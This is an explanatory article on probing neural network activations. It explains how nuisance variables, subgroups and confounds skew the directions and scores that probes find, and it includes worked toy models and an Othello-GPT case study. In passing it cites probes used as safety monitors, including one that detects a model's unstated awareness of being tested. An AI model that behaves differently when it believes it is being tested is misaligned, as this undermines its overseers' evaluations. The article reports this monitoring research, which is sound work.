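# Nuisance variables and subgroups as confounds in probing neural networks

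## What does a probe measure, and what is a nuisance variable?

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network's internal activations carry. A researcher runs the network on inputs with a known property, such as sentences known to be true or false, records the activations, and trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the property from them. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain something that correlates with the property. It can be harder to identify what that is, because true and false sentences, or harmful and harmless requests, usually also differ in other ways, such as topic, length, wording or source dataset.

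### Activations, probes and directions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the previous layer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. The list at one layer, for one token or one input, is an activation. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fed true and false statements one at a time to LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, and kept the layer 12 activation over the last token, which gave them 4,096 numbers per statement. They chose layer 12 because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each class. Other studies, such as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant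 Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), choose the layer by the probe's score on held-out data. A different layer or token can give a different answer, so a probing result is specific to the layer and token used.

The label is the value the probe has to predict. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no label, logistic regression turns the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. For a numerical label, such as a city's latitude, ridge regression uses the sum itself as the prediction and finds weights that keep the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights. Training changes only w and b, not the network. The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the probe's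 output rises fastest, and researchers often interpret this as the network's "truth direction" or "harm direction".

Averaging activations can also give a direction. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation for inputs with one label minus the average activation for inputs with the other.

These two methods can disagree, and a toy case shows how. Imagine a network whose activations have only two entries, and four sentences, each either true or false and either long or short. Truth adds 1 to the first entry and falsehood subtracts 1 from it. Length adds 1 to both entries and shortness subtracts 1 from both. The four activations are then:

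- long and true: (2, 1)
- short and true: (0, −1)
- long and false: (0, 1)
- short and false: (−2, −1)

The true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the axis on which this network represents truth. Logistic regression, trained to convergence, finds the direction (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Along (1, −1), the effect of length cancels, so both true sentences score 1 and both false ones score −1. Along the difference of means, the short true sentence and the long false one both score 0, so this direction can't separate them.

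Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe how the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from a second feature when that feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the direction of interest. The tilt separates the classes more cleanly, which helps in classifying more inputs of the same kind, but it misleads someone who wants to find the direction that represents truth in the network.

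### Scores

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe labels correctly. In the toy case, the logistic direction gets four out of four. The difference of means gets three out of four with the threshold anywhere between the two tied sentences and either neighbour. Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the mix of labels. For example, if nine sentences in ten are true, a rule that labels every sentence "true" is 90 percent accurate.

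AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. The toy case has four pairs of one true and one false sentence. The difference of means ranks three pairs correctly and ties on one, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875, compared with 1 for the logistic direction. Some papers shorten AUROC to AUC or report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

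For numerical labels, the usual score is R-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the label. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. On new data, the score can be negative. The same score is not always equally strong evidence. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that an R-squared of 0.6 may reflect only what simple features of the input already predict.

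### History and current use

Probing has a forerunner in neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers in the 2000s trained linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain was representing at a given moment. For language models, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places without changing it.

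Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found that they could read many properties from activations, including parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Belinkov surveyed this and other criticisms of probing, including weak baselines and the gap between correlation and causation. He concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a network's representations are hard to support, but that better controls allow relative claims about how easily one can extract a property.

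Probes are now widely used, and Garg calls them "the workhorse of interpretability". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model computes anyway, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. The best ones performed as well as a prompted language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the price. The same team found that existing kinds of probe, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests ten linear probes, some of them differences of means and some trained classifiers, as detectors of a model's unstated awareness that it is being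 tested.

### What a probing study may claim

Probing studies make claims of three kinds, and the evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a probe can decode the property. Even this claim needs care, because decoding measures how accessible information is and is a poor measure of how much there is. Alain and Bengio trained probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. The error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last of the sixteen blocks they measured, even though no layer can add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked. The later layers rearrange the existing information until a weighted sum can extract it. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not decode the property at that point in the network.

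A study may also make a stronger claim about geometry, such as that truth lies along a single direction, that two directions are at a certain angle, that a property takes up two dimensions, or that activations form clusters or a curve. Good decoding doesn't establish any of these claims, because many directions can decode the same property. In the toy case, two directions 45 degrees apart both score well, and real networks behave similarly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful requests from four families of base models and ran them on two successors in each family, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. The AUROC stayed about the same, although the direction for harmfulness had turned by up to 35 degrees.

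The most ambitious claim is that the network uses the property, in the sense that its outputs depend on it. Belinkov's survey treats the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of probing, because the probe is trained afterwards and plays no part in what the network does. Testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to a model's activations while it judged false statements, and measured how far its answers moved towards "true". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. Subtracting the directions while the model judged true statements gave 0.19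 and 0.90, respectively. The two kinds of probe had classified the test statements about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

Interventions have given mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes decode. Belinkov reports one study in which adjusting activations with a probe for grammatical number improved a model's verb agreement, and another in which removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much.

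A probe can detect hallucination without locating it or identifying neurons that strongly affect the model's answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse logistic probe, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. On trivia questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.811 using only nine neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The evidence that hallucination resides in these particular neurons was much weaker, because across three datasets 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with neurons outside the selection, any of which might have replaced them in the probe. Silencing the nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, one percentage point below the 48.2 percent it reached when random neurons from the same layers were silenced.

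### Nuisance variables, subgroups and confounds

A nuisance variable is a property of the inputs that affects the activations but is not under study. Inputs that share a value of it form a subgroup. In the toy case, sentence length is a nuisance variable, and the long and short sentences form two subgroups. For the Gemini probes, prompt length is a nuisance variable.

A nuisance variable becomes a confound when it is associated with the label in the data, so that a probe can use it in place of the label. If we remove the short true sentence and the long false one from the toy case, the remaining true sentence is long and the remaining false one is short. The difference of means becomes (4, 2), which mixes truth and length, and we can't separate the two using only the remaining points.

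*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a probe trained to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The probe had a published AUROC of 69.8 out of 100 on a standard benchmark. In that benchmark, the texts from the training data were older than the others, and so differed in topic and style. A classifier with no access to the model could separate them well. Braun writes that a probe trained to tell two sets apart "will use anything that separates them". On a test without the difference in dates, the same method scored 54.0 and 51.9, where chance is 50. The models in that test had been trained on the texts only once or twice, so weaker memorization may explain part of the drop, but the difference in dates is the more likely explanation for most of the original score.

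Whether a variable is a confound depends on the dataset. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about city locations and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, so a probe trained on either set could score well by tracking the probability of the text instead of its truth. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that completion is false.

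A nuisance variable can do harm even when the data are balanced, with the same mix of labels in every subgroup. The table shows why by crossing truth with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), using statements of the kind that Bürger and colleagues collected. Each cell gives the value of one entry of the activation in an invented network.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative** | The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. (+1) | The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'. (−1) |
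| **Negated** | The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'. (−1) | The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'. (+1) |

With equally many sentences in each cell, polarity has zero correlation with truth, so it is not a confound here, but it does reverse how this entry relates to truth. The entry ranks every true sentence above every false one among affirmative sentences (an AUROC of 1), and every false sentence above every true one among negated sentences (an AUROC of 0). Over all four cells, the AUROC is 0.5 and the difference of means is zero, so someone who looked only at the overall figures would conclude that the entry has nothing to do with truth. Bürger and colleagues found a direction in LLaMA3-8B that behaves almost exactly like this.

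Pooled data are data from all subgroups, analysed together without regard to subgroup. A within-subgroup direction is the direction that separates the label's values inside one subgroup. In the table, the within-subgroup directions are exact opposites, so they cancel when the data are pooled. In the example with long and short sentences, the difference of means is (2, 0) in both subgroups and in the pooled data. Length only adds spread there, but that spread alone turned the logistic direction by 45 degrees.

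## How do subgroups change the direction that a probe finds?

Sentence length and negation distort a probe in different ways, but one small model can describe both. The model has a label, one nuisance variable and three directions, and is simple enough that we can work out by hand which direction each kind of probe will find.

### A model with three directions

Let the label y be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let the nuisance variable n be +1 in one subgroup and −1 in the other. Suppose the network turns each sentence into

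activation = a·y·u + b·n·v + c·y·n·w + noise

where u, v and w are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other (so w is now a direction in activation space, not a probe's weights). The label moves the activation along u with strength a, and the nuisance variable moves it along v with strength b. The vector w is the interaction direction. The product y·n is +1 when the two variables agree and −1 when they differ, so position along w encodes their XOR. The noise averages zero and has the same spread in every direction.

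To find the difference of means, write m1 for the average of n among the positives and m0 for its average among the negatives. If 80 percent of the true sentences have n = +1, for example, then m1 is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Setting y to +1 gives the average activation of the positives, a·u + b·m1·v + c·m1·w. Setting it to −1 gives the average of the negatives, −a·u + b·m0·v − c·m0·w. Subtracting the negatives from the positives leaves

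difference of means = 2a·u + b(m1 − m0)·v + c(m1 + m0)·w

The part along u is what the researcher is looking for, and it doesn't depend on how the dataset mixes the subgroups.

The part along v is the confound. It appears only if the nuisance variable affects the activations (b is not zero) and is associated with the label (m1 and m0 differ). Its size is proportional to b times the difference between m1 and m0, so even a slight association can produce a large confound when b is large. For example, suppose b is ten times a, and 55 percent of true sentences and 45 percent of false ones are long. The part along v is then as large as the part along u.

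The part along w depends on the sum of m1 and m0, so it can remain even when polarity has no association with truth. For example, if 90 percent of the true sentences and 90 percent of the false ones are affirmative, there is no association and the part along v vanishes. But m1 + m0 is 1.6, so the difference of means is 2a·u + 1.6c·w, which is close to the direction for affirmative sentences alone. Both unwanted parts are certain to vanish only if each class is split evenly between the subgroups.

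### Directions inside each subgroup

In the subgroup with n = +1, the activation is y(a·u + c·w) + b·v + noise, so the label moves it along a·u + c·w. In the other subgroup, the label moves it along a·u − c·w. The nuisance variable's own effect, b, shifts all activations in a subgroup equally, which changes the best threshold for a probe within that subgroup but not the best direction.

The cosine of the angle between the two directions is (a² − c²)/(a² + c²). The cosine is 1 when c is zero, because both subgroups then share one direction. When c is half of a, the cosine is 0.6 and the directions are 53 degrees apart. When c equals a, they are at right angles. If c is larger than a, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained in one subgroup tends to rank the other subgroup's sentences backwards. A researcher who knows which subgroup each sentence belongs to can recover a·u as half the sum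 of the two directions and c·w as half their difference.

In the extreme case, a is zero and each of the four combinations has the same number of sentences, as in the earlier table of affirmative and negated sentences. If the noise is small, the label is perfectly separable in each subgroup, but the pooled difference of means is zero. The four group averages sit at the corners of a rectangle, with the true sentences at one pair of opposite corners and the false ones at the other, so no straight line separates them. Logistic regression also fails. With equal classes, the slope of its loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference of means, so the loss is flat there. Because the loss is convex, that flat point is a minimum, and training ends with all weights at zero. Every direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although a line that cuts off a single corner would label about three quarters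 of the sentences correctly.

A nonlinear probe may still be able to recover the label. Multiplying the position along v by the position along w gives b·c·y, apart from noise, because n² is always 1. If b is also zero, no probe can recover the label from the pooled data, because the activation then shows only whether y and n agree, not which subgroup a sentence came from.

### Difference of means against classifier weights

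An ordinary confound can change the direction even without an interaction. Suppose that a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0, and that 80 percent of the true sentences are long but only 40 percent of the false ones are. Then m1 is 0.6 and m0 is −0.2, so the difference of means is 2u + 2.4v. This is about 50 degrees away from u, which makes it closer to the length direction than to the truth direction.

A linear classifier trained on the same data does much better. The easiest to calculate is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the pooled covariance matrix. This matrix describes how much each entry of the activations varies within the classes and how the entries vary together. Linear discriminant analysis gives the best possible classifier when each class is a single bell-shaped cloud and the clouds have the same shape. Here each class has two clouds,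 one for each length, so the classifier is only close to the best.

If the classes are equal in size and the noise has variance 1, the variance within a class is 1 along u. Along v, mixing long and short sentences adds to the noise variance. The variance of n is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 among the true sentences and 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 among the false ones, which averages 0.8. Multiplying by b² and adding the noise variance gives 9 × 0.8 + 1 = 8.2. The classifier divides the 2 along u by 1 and the 2.4 along v by 8.2, which gives 2u + 0.29v, about 8 degrees from u.

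The two methods find different directions because the difference of means depends only on each class's average, while the classifier also accounts for the spread within each class. The classifier gives less weight to directions in which that spread is large, and variation in sentence length adds a lot of spread.

The table shows the effect on accuracy. Each threshold is midway between the two class averages in the original data. In the last column, the association is reversed, so 40 percent of true sentences and 80 percent of false ones are long.

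| Direction | Angle from u | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy with the association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| u itself | 0° | 84% | 84% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 8° | 86% | 78% |
| Difference of means | 50° | 72% | 35% |

The classifier's remaining tilt raises its accuracy because length is evidence about the label. In the original data, a long sentence is twice as likely to be true as false, and a short one is three times as likely to be false as true. A classifier that makes some use of length beats the network's actual truth direction by two points, so the most accurate probe is not the one that best represents the feature. The classifier loses eight points when the association between length and truth is reversed.

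Classifier weights are not always the better guide to a feature's direction. In the example, u and v are at right angles. If they overlap, the classifier has its own error, as in the earlier case where logistic regression turned 45 degrees away from the truth axis. The next table keeps a = 1, b = 3 and the same noise, but varies the angle between u and v and whether length is associated with truth. Half of each class is long when there is no association, and 80 percent of one class and 40 percent of the other are long when there is.

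| Angle between u and v | Length associated with truth? | Error of the difference of means | Error of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | No | 0° | 0° |
| 90° | Yes | 50° towards v | 8° towards v |
| 45° | No | 0° | 39° away from v |
| 45° | Yes | 25° towards v | 27° away from v |

Association skews the difference of means, and overlap skews the classifier's direction. In the last row, both are off by about the same amount in opposite ways. A large angle between the two directions is therefore a sign that some other variable is affecting the data, but the angle alone doesn't show which direction to trust.

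### Why weights are not the feature's own direction

Neuroimaging researchers ran into the overlap problem before language model researchers did. They commonly trained a linear classifier on brain activity and treated the regions with large weights as the ones involved in a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this interpretation can be badly wrong, and warned that a surgeon who relied on it might cut the wrong tissue.

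Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second channel gets a weight of the same size as the first, even though it contains none of the signal.

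In a second example, the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The two classes average (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between them. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Linear discriminant analysis then gives weights proportional to (1, 2). The second channel has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, but using it raises the classifier's correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92, because it cancels noise that the two channels share.

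Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the data, and call the way the signal appears in the data an activation pattern. For a probe with one output, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the data multiplied by the weights, up to scale. In the example, the first entry of the pattern is 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42 and the second is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, so the pattern correctly shows the signal in the first channel only.

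They also compared weights and patterns in simulations with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an unregularised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns calculated from the same classifiers had correlations of at least 0.96. Penalties that push most weights to zero don't solve the problem either, because a classifier that uses a few channels may be extracting a signal that is present in many. Similarly, a sparse probe that picks out a handful of neurons may be using a signal that is present in many others.

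*Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution* (2017) applied this analysis to deep networks. It notes that a linear model trained on a signal and a disturbance will set its weights at right angles to the disturbance. The disturbance therefore largely determines the direction of the weights, as length did in the earlier toy case.

The pattern corrects for overlap but not for association, which limits its use against confounds. As *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out, the weights of linear discriminant analysis are the inverse covariance times the difference of means, so multiplying by the covariance removes the influence of variables that only help to cancel noise and leaves the difference of means. In the example with long and short sentences, the conversion takes the classifier's direction from 2u +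 0.29v back to 2u + 2.4v, which increases the error from 8 degrees to 50. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no method they discuss can separate correlated processes, and that data analysis can't distinguish a correlation that comes from the brain from one that comes from a poor choice of stimuli.

*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) shows that the pattern depends on the classifier only through the classifier's predictions. Two probes with very different weights but the same outputs therefore have the same pattern, and an entry can have a large value in the pattern even if the probe gives it a weight of zero. The pattern describes how the data vary with the probe's output, not which entries the probe uses.

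### Evidence from neural networks

In image networks, the direction that a probe finds for a concept such as "striped" or "horse" is called a concept activation vector, and researchers usually take it from a classifier's weights. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared that direction with the activation pattern, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the mean activations for examples with and without the concept.

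They needed a known direction to compare with, so they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as the same photograph of a skin lesion with and without a timestamp. They took the shift in activations from one image to the other as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three of their controlled datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, were. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

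The difference matters when researchers use the direction to study or change the network. One popular test measures how much a network's output changes when its activations move along the concept direction. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which the output doesn't depend on the concept. The test correctly gave a sensitivity of zero when it used the difference of means, but when it used the classifier's direction, the sensitivity was positive or negative depending on the angle of an unrelated disturbance.

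They also used the directions to train networks not to rely on the timestamps. In VGG16, the share of the network's decision that a standard attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of means, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with four kinds of classifier. The benefit was much smaller in the two other networks they tried. In ResNet18, for example, the share fell from 0.30 to 0.28 with the difference of means and to 0.29 with the classifiers.

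One of their exceptions seems to come from a confound. In a dataset of hand X-rays, they brightened some images from a single age group and then tried to remove ResNet18's reliance on brightness. On test images that had all been brightened, the network scored 0.67 when corrected with the difference of means and 0.74 when corrected with logistic regression. They suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction. In the three-direction model, such signals would enter through the part along v.

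Probes on language models have a similar gap between weights and patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from two models' step-by-step reasoning into runs in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which of these activations would lead to the correct answer. Over 25 tasks and three layers per model, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of more than 70 degrees. The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99.

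The difference of means was also more stable than the probe's weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights in the two models, and 0.99 for the difference of means. But a stable direction can still be confounded. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the correct answer more often than later ones, so position in the text is associated with the label. If position also affects the activations, it contributes to the difference of means in all five versions.

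Marks and Tegmark's interventions, in which the difference of means had the larger effect, are also consistent with this. It seems reasonable to prefer the difference of means for steering or editing a network, and a classifier for detecting a property in more data of the same kind. Neither choice helps to show that the direction is free of a confound.

### Accurate probes that never saw the concept

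One response to these problems is to interpret only a probe's accuracy and ignore its weights, which *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) calls a simple remedy. This is safe for claims about decoding alone, but much of the accuracy can come from a confound. In the example with long and short sentences, a probe that uses only sentence length is 70 percent accurate.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how large this effect can be in a real network, ResNet50. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then ran this probe on more images without the object until they had 50 false positives. For horses, these might be pictures of empty pastures. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate the false positives from the original images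 without the object.

The second probe was trained on images without the object, but it still detected the object in new images with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probe and 50 percent for guessing. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms.

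The result shows that a probe can reach about this accuracy without the concept. It is weaker evidence of how much the ordinary probes relied on background, because the false alarms are by definition the images that score highest along the ordinary probe's direction. A probe trained to pick them out would therefore resemble the original to some extent, whatever the original had learned. Some false alarms may also share features with the object itself, as a donkey does with a horse.

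In a separate and more direct test of reliance on background, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test images and pasted them onto random backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent for classifier probes and from 80 to 54 percent for difference-of-means probes. For probes trained to mark where the object was in the image, and not just whether it was present, accuracy fell only from 63 to 59 percent. Pasted images are also unusual in ways other than their background, which may explain part of the decline, but the smaller decline for the probes trained on location suggests that background explains much of it.

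Difference-of-means probes were no more robust here than classifiers, although they did well with inserted timestamps. According to the model, this may be because a timestamp that a researcher inserts at random has little association with the rest of the picture, whereas horses and pastures naturally occur together. In the study, classifiers also improved as the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per class, but difference-of-means probes didn't. More data of the same kind make the averages more precise but leave m1 − m0 unchanged, so the probe's direction still has a part along v.

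The probes still partly captured the concept. When the researchers moved activations along the direction for "dog", the network's scores for dog breeds rose about 70 percent of the time, while its scores for most unrelated classes rose about half the time. This held for every kind of probe they tried. An ordinary probe's direction seems to mix the concept with its usual surroundings, as 2u + 2.4v mixes truth with length.

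### Where real activations depart from the model

The formula for the difference of means holds for any real dataset with two binary variables, provided that a·u, b·v and c·w can be any three vectors. Such a dataset has only four groups, and an overall average, an effect of y, an effect of n and an effect of y·n can always reproduce four group averages exactly. The angles and accuracies calculated above depend on further assumptions.

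A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Many researchers think that networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. If so, most features overlap slightly with many others, and a classifier's weights will tilt away from the overlapping features that vary most in the training data.

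It is also unrealistic to assume that noise has equal spread in every direction, because much of the noise in the model is the network's response to everything else in the input, which is far larger in some dimensions than in others. Rescaling the activations alone can change a classifier's direction. In a toy example, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the axis that carried the concept by 1,000. The classifier's weight on that axis shrank accordingly, which turned the classifier's direction away from the concept. Mehrafarin and Konstas rescaled every dimension to the same spread before training so that a few highly variable ones would not dominate.

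Real data also contain many nuisance variables. Each one contributes to the difference of means, and the researcher sees only the total. Two classes with the same sentence lengths may still differ in topic, vocabulary or source. Many of these variables are continuous or have more than two values, and the same is true of some labels, such as a city's latitude.

Finally, the calculations assume enough data to know every average and covariance exactly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had 100 training images for each probe and far more dimensions than images, and logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Many directions then fit the data equally well, and the training procedure selects one. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps on random samples, tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.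 Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, produced noticeably different weights.

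## What happens when a feature is coded differently in each subgroup?

A network can represent a feature clearly and still reverse the feature's direction from one subgroup to another. A linear probe trained on pooled data then does badly, even though a separate probe for each subgroup would do well. Researchers have studied two cases in detail: the colour of the discs in a network trained on the board game Othello, and the truth of sentences with and without the word "not".

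### Black and white discs in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as D3 or E3, with no mention of colours, players or a board, and the network learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error on new games was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers left out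 of training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20 percent of the squares in every layer. On a network with random weights they mislabeled 27 to 29 percent, so training had added little that a linear probe could find. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, mislabeled only 1.7 percent in the best layer of the trained network and about 26 percent on the random one. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

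In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy in the best layer with these labels, while their linear probes for colour never got above 75 percent.

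In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer version of the network and found the same contrast. The table gives the percentage accuracy after each layer, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

| Layer | Linear, colour (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, colour (Li and colleagues) | Linear, colour (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, mine or yours (Hazineh and colleagues) |
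|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The labels also affect what the layers seem to do. With colour labels, the linear probes are about as accurate after the first layer as after the sixth, which suggests that the layers in between add nothing to the network's representation of the board. With the relative labels, the error falls from 9.2 percent to 0.5 percent over the same layers, so the network is evidently still computing the board state in them.

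### Why colour is an XOR

Let y be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let n be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. There are four combinations:

| Player to move | Disc | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Black (n = +1) | Black (y = +1) | Mine (r = +1) |
| Black (n = +1) | White (y = −1) | Yours (r = −1) |
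| White (n = −1) | Black (y = +1) | Yours (r = −1) |
| White (n = −1) | White (y = −1) | Mine (r = +1) |

In every row, r = y·n. Multiplying both sides by n gives y = r·n, because n² is always 1. Colour is therefore the XOR of the owner and the player to move, so neither alone is enough to determine it.

Suppose the network stores a disc's owner along a direction w. The activation then contains r·w, which equals y·n·w. This is the interaction term of the earlier three-direction model, and the network has no separate term for colour, so a is zero. Black moves first and the players normally alternate, so it is black's turn at odd steps and white's at even steps. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same convention for its labels. A black disc therefore moves the activation towards +w at odd steps and towards −w at even steps.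 Linear colour probes trained only on odd steps or only on even steps would both work well, but their weights would point in opposite directions. When the researchers pooled all the steps, the two directions cancelled.

This also explains why the colour probes scored about 75 percent and not much less. Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can still detect it. The board starts with four discs and gains one with every move, so over a full game an average of about 47 percent of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 47 + 53/2, or 73.5 percent.

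The colour probes do slightly better than that, perhaps partly because colour is weakly associated with the player to move. Each move flips some of the opponent's discs, so black discs are more common just after black has moved. A linear probe can exploit this association without any information about the particular disc. The player who originally placed each disc is a better predictor of its colour, and Garg found that this alone gives an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the linear colour probe.

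A nonlinear probe can do much better because the activation also carries information about whose turn it is. The probe can combine this with the disc's owner to work out its colour, which amounts to multiplying r by n. Li and colleagues were therefore right that the network's activations determine the colours and that no linear probe could read them well from the pooled data. But they were wrong to treat the linear probes' failure as a fact about how the network represents the board in general, because the activations encode the same board linearly when it is described by who owns each disc. Nanda and colleagues present their result as adding to the earlier work, not contradicting it.

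The new labels don't give the probe an unfair advantage, because it receives only the activation and uses the same weights at every step. The researcher needs to know whose turn it is only to convert black and white to "mine" and "yours", or back.

The rules of the game also help explain why the network uses the relative labels. Hazineh and colleagues point out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A network that tracks owners can therefore apply one rule at every step instead of separate rules for black and white. In line with this explanation, both teams found attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, that attend only to every second move and so follow either the current player's moves or the opponent's. In the third and fourth layers of Hazineh and colleagues' network, more than 99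 percent of the heads were of this kind.

### Changing the board inside the network

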